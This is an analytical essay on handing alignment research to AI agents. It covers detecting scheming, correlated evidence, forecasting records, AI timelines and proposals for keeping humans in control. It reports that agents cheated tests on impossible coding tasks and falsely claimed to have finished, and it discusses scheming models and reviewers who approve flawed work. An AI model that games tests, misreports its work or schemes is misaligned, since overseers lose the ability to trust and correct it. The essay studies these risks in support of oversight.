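Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine a plan for handing alignment research to AI in stages. Developers first build agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents aren't *scheming* (pursuing a hidden goal). The agents then help gather evidence that the next generation isn't scheming either, and each generation does more of the research than the last. People hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task. The plan draws on earlier proposals, including Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) and Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025).

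The condition for the handover is hard to apply because on some alignment tasks nobody can reliably tell who did better. Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success and experts agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A *fuzzy* task has no such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can check whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can say exactly what makes that true. The plan has a problem with *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, where the criteria are unclear and human judgment is also systematically flawed.

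Research that makes models more capable rarely depends on results that are hard to check, because a team can train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely release a powerful model to find out whether it will do something harmful, so they measure proxies, such as its answers to questions that test honesty, or how well a technique works on a weaker model. Someone then has to judge what those results show about how the powerful model will behave in use. If a model answers 1,000 test questions honestly, that is good evidence about similar questions, but much weaker evidence about what it will do when it detects that nobody is checking.

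Someone also has to combine the results into one estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming. This is hard because the results usually aren't independent. Studies share assumptions and methods, agents share weights and training data, and human reviewers share biases. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new agent isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how agents behave.

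They give no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the odds of scheming start out even and each of ten studies halves them. If the studies are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose that, with all the results in, there is still a 20% chance that the studies share a false assumption and show nothing. In that case the probability of scheming is still 50%, so overall

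$$P(\text{scheming}) = 0.8 \times \frac{1}{1025} + 0.2 \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 10\%$$

| Remaining chance that the shared assumption is false | Risk after ten studies | Risk after twenty studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

Ten more studies of the same kind would barely reduce the risk. A test that lowered the chance that the assumption is wrong from 20% to 5% would cut the risk by about three quarters. But someone has to notice that all the studies depend on the assumption and judge how likely it is to be wrong.

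Research by people has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse in research by AI. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents produce so much work that reviewers have less time for each piece, and later solutions may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

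Agents already make misleading claims. Bowkis and colleagues cite two developers' 2026 reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These errors were fairly easy to catch, so they aren't evidence that reviewers would miss subtler ones.

Keeping the judgment with people wouldn't make it reliable. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. They recovered because later work could expose the mistake, but a team that wrongly declares a dangerous model safe may not get the chance to correct its error. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect undetected errors whether people or agents do the assessing. The safety researchers in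 TASTE at first agreed with one another barely more often than chance, which is consistent with that expectation.

The argument works better as a warning against handing over these judgments than as a forecast that people will keep them. In Bowkis and colleagues' own sketch of a later stage, agents invent new metrics and increasingly write the safety assessments, while people review the results much as a funder reviews the work it paid for. A company in a hurry could reach that stage before anyone knows how to check the assessments.

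### Whether good judgment can carry over

The main reply is that agents could learn good judgment on tasks people can check, then apply it to tasks people can't. Forecasting offers some support. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

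A safety assessment is also a forecast, and Bowkis and colleagues note that safety assessment and forecasting both involve combining correlated judgments. Alexander says it is still unclear how well AI forecasters will do on less traditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A safety assessment predicts what a model would do if people released it. An election forecaster eventually learns who won, but if a released model behaves badly, the feedback may come too late to be useful.

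Developers could also try to understand generalization well enough to predict when good judgment will carry over to a hard task without testing that task directly, an idea for which Bowkis and colleagues cite Carlsmith. Alternatively, developers could split a hard judgment into parts that people can check, for instance by having two AI systems debate until their disagreement comes down to one claim. Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts will still require judgment, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine correlated probabilities, the same difficulty as in the ten studies.

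One proposed test would give agents research that was finished after their training data ends, since the answers are now known. Researchers could show an agent only the evidence available at the time and ask which conclusions would hold up. If agents trained on checkable tasks consistently beat experienced researchers at this, even when the studies shared a hidden flaw, that would be strong evidence against the view that judgment stays with people wherever success can't be measured.

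### Diversity in place of taste

Wen and colleagues see evaluation design as the next bottleneck in alignment research, but they don't treat it as permanent. They argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would make it possible to work on problems that have no usable score, presumably because a strong model could then learn from flawed human judgments without copying the flaws. The methods their agents found transferred unevenly, so they weren't a general solution.

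They also write that if research taste means only choosing directions that turn out well, it's "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". In their example, estimating the probability that each of the teacher's labels is correct sounds elegant but might do worse than simply training the student on its own predictions.

How well diversity can replace taste depends on how much computation each try takes. Suppose one in ten of an expert's ideas works, but only one in a hundred of an agent's. The expert has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the agent needs about 105 tries to match that. If a try takes half an hour on one processor, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the extra 95 tries take about two days. If a try means training a large model for a month, they take almost eight years, or a month with 95 times as much hardware.

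The calculation assumes that the agent's ideas are independent, but they often aren't. Chen and colleagues also found no link between the variety of their agents' ideas and performance. Across ten alignment failures, variety stayed level or fell slightly while scores kept rising. This may be because those problems already had good methods that the agents could refine.

The calculation also assumes that a score identifies the idea that works. Without a score, someone has to judge the results of a hundred varied ideas. Wen and colleagues' suggestion therefore applies to searching for a method, not to the taste needed to decide what counts as success. They expect that decision to get harder. Their agents' ideas are still understandable, but if developers reward only outcomes, agents may eventually produce what they call "alien science", which people can't easily verify. They propose training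 agents to make their work legible.

### The record of past forecasts

People who expect AI to take over the remaining judgments can cite many things it did sooner than expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July.

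The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly from a belief that finding new insights would be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers.

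Some forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far.

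All of these forecasts concern things that somebody can count or check, which is hard to avoid because nobody can score a forecast without an outcome. Their record is therefore little help in predicting how soon AI will be able to judge what an honesty test shows. It is a better reason to distrust claims that a *measurable* ability is decades away.

### From 2027 to 2040

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel greatly shortened his AI timelines because of AI's progress in mathematics. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The essay also quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry".

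Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, so a good question can be worth more than an answer. AI companies mostly want models that train more efficiently and perform better, which a long series of well-defined experiments can provide.

This is a good reply for capabilities research, where Bowkis and colleagues also see clear feedback. It doesn't help with alignment, where the difficulty is knowing whether an experiment measured the right thing. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel's general view is that AI learns a skill only where there are many verifiable examples to train on. If he is right, AI could automate most capabilities research, and people would still have to judge whether the resulting systems were safe, with less time to do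 it.

Other forecasters use different milestones. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a forecast for research with no human involvement. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil compared their expectations in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
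| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Clark | AI research with no human involved | At least 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% likely before 2029 |
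| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software can keep producing better software. In the fast scenario, AI systems find more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of processors and data, the improved systems find further savings, and ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak to give it a high probability. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029.

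Erdil has tended to forecast cautiously. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil acknowledged having been too pessimistic in 2023 about progress in mathematics. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu was headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", so a median of 2040 is probably a move toward shorter timelines. Patel concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

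These dates are not forecasts of when people will stop choosing what AI research is for. A company could automate every experiment and still have a person decide what to optimize. But the forecasts suggest that any advantage people still have in designing evaluations may have to survive much stronger models within a few years. Developers could check whether it does with each new generation of models by having people and agents design safety tests separately, then counting which tests caught more of the problems that later came to light. If the human-designed tests kept catching more problems while models improved at everything measurable, that would be evidence against the view that this judgment will soon be automated too.

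### Decisions that people keep by right

A patient decides whether to have an operation because the patient will live with the result, even though the surgeon knows more medicine. If some decisions about AI are like this, people have a reason to keep making them no matter how skilled machines become or how well they score on benchmarks.

Microsoft relied on a similar idea in the draft code of conduct it released for its AI models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and would guide model development from 2027. In Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the draft as a kind of constitution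 for future models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Such a rule applies even when the model is right to disagree with a person.

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Their proposal goes further than Microsoft's draft, which gives people the right to stop a model, because it also aims to keep the gap in ability small enough for people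 to know when to stop one.

The proposal would allow the limits to loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is about right if each company decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if someone independent decides. Either way, the decision is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, so whoever has the right to make it still needs skill.

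Someone also has to choose how to measure capability. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If companies adopted it anyway, a model could stay under the limit while becoming more dangerous in ways perplexity doesn't capture.

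### Approving what one cannot check

Suppose a company's board will release a model only if the probability of scheming is below 1%. Choosing 1% is a judgment about acceptable risk that research skill alone can't settle. But the ten studies described earlier gave a risk of 0.1% or 10%, depending on one assumption. If the board can't evaluate that assumption, whoever writes the assessment effectively decides whether the company releases the model.

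A board that approves everything it receives scores differently on the three measures of human judgment. It does not affect the outcome, so by the sensitivity measure no judgment remains. It also spends almost no expert time, yet it keeps full responsibility. Its members are accountable for decisions they do not really make, which may be worse than openly leaving those decisions to the machine, because outsiders will assume that somebody checked.

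People can exercise judgment over work they don't fully understand. Judges do this with expert witnesses by asking about their track records, hearing from the other side and looking for contradictions. A board given a model's assessment could commission a second one or ask what evidence would change the conclusion. But a similar model might repeat the first one's mistakes, so the board would have to know enough to find a source with different weaknesses.

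Whether such oversight works is an empirical question. Suppose 10% of proposals have a serious flaw, and a reviewer approves 98% of the sound proposals and 95% of the flawed ones. Then 9.7% of the approved proposals are still flawed (0.095/0.977), so the review achieved almost nothing. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could measure this, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with help from AI. If reviewers approved the flawed work about as often as the sound work, that would be strong evidence that they could no longer tell the two apart, even though they still had the right to decide.

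Careful review also takes a lot of time. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report on a study of coding agents, in which human review offset the efficiency gains and companies shipped no more software than before. Such a company can speed up by reviewing less, and requiring a person to approve each change won't prevent this if that person can approve changes without reading them.

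People may also have to use their right to decide before the evidence is clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants developers to pause work on better algorithms for frontier AI until security and alignment are ready. According to Patel's summary, Christiano sees a one in three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Many forecasters would put the chance much lower, and a pause would be costly if they are right. The claim that people are keeping these decisions by right would be weaker if companies raised their agreed limits whenever a model came close to them, without new evidence that the safeguards worked.
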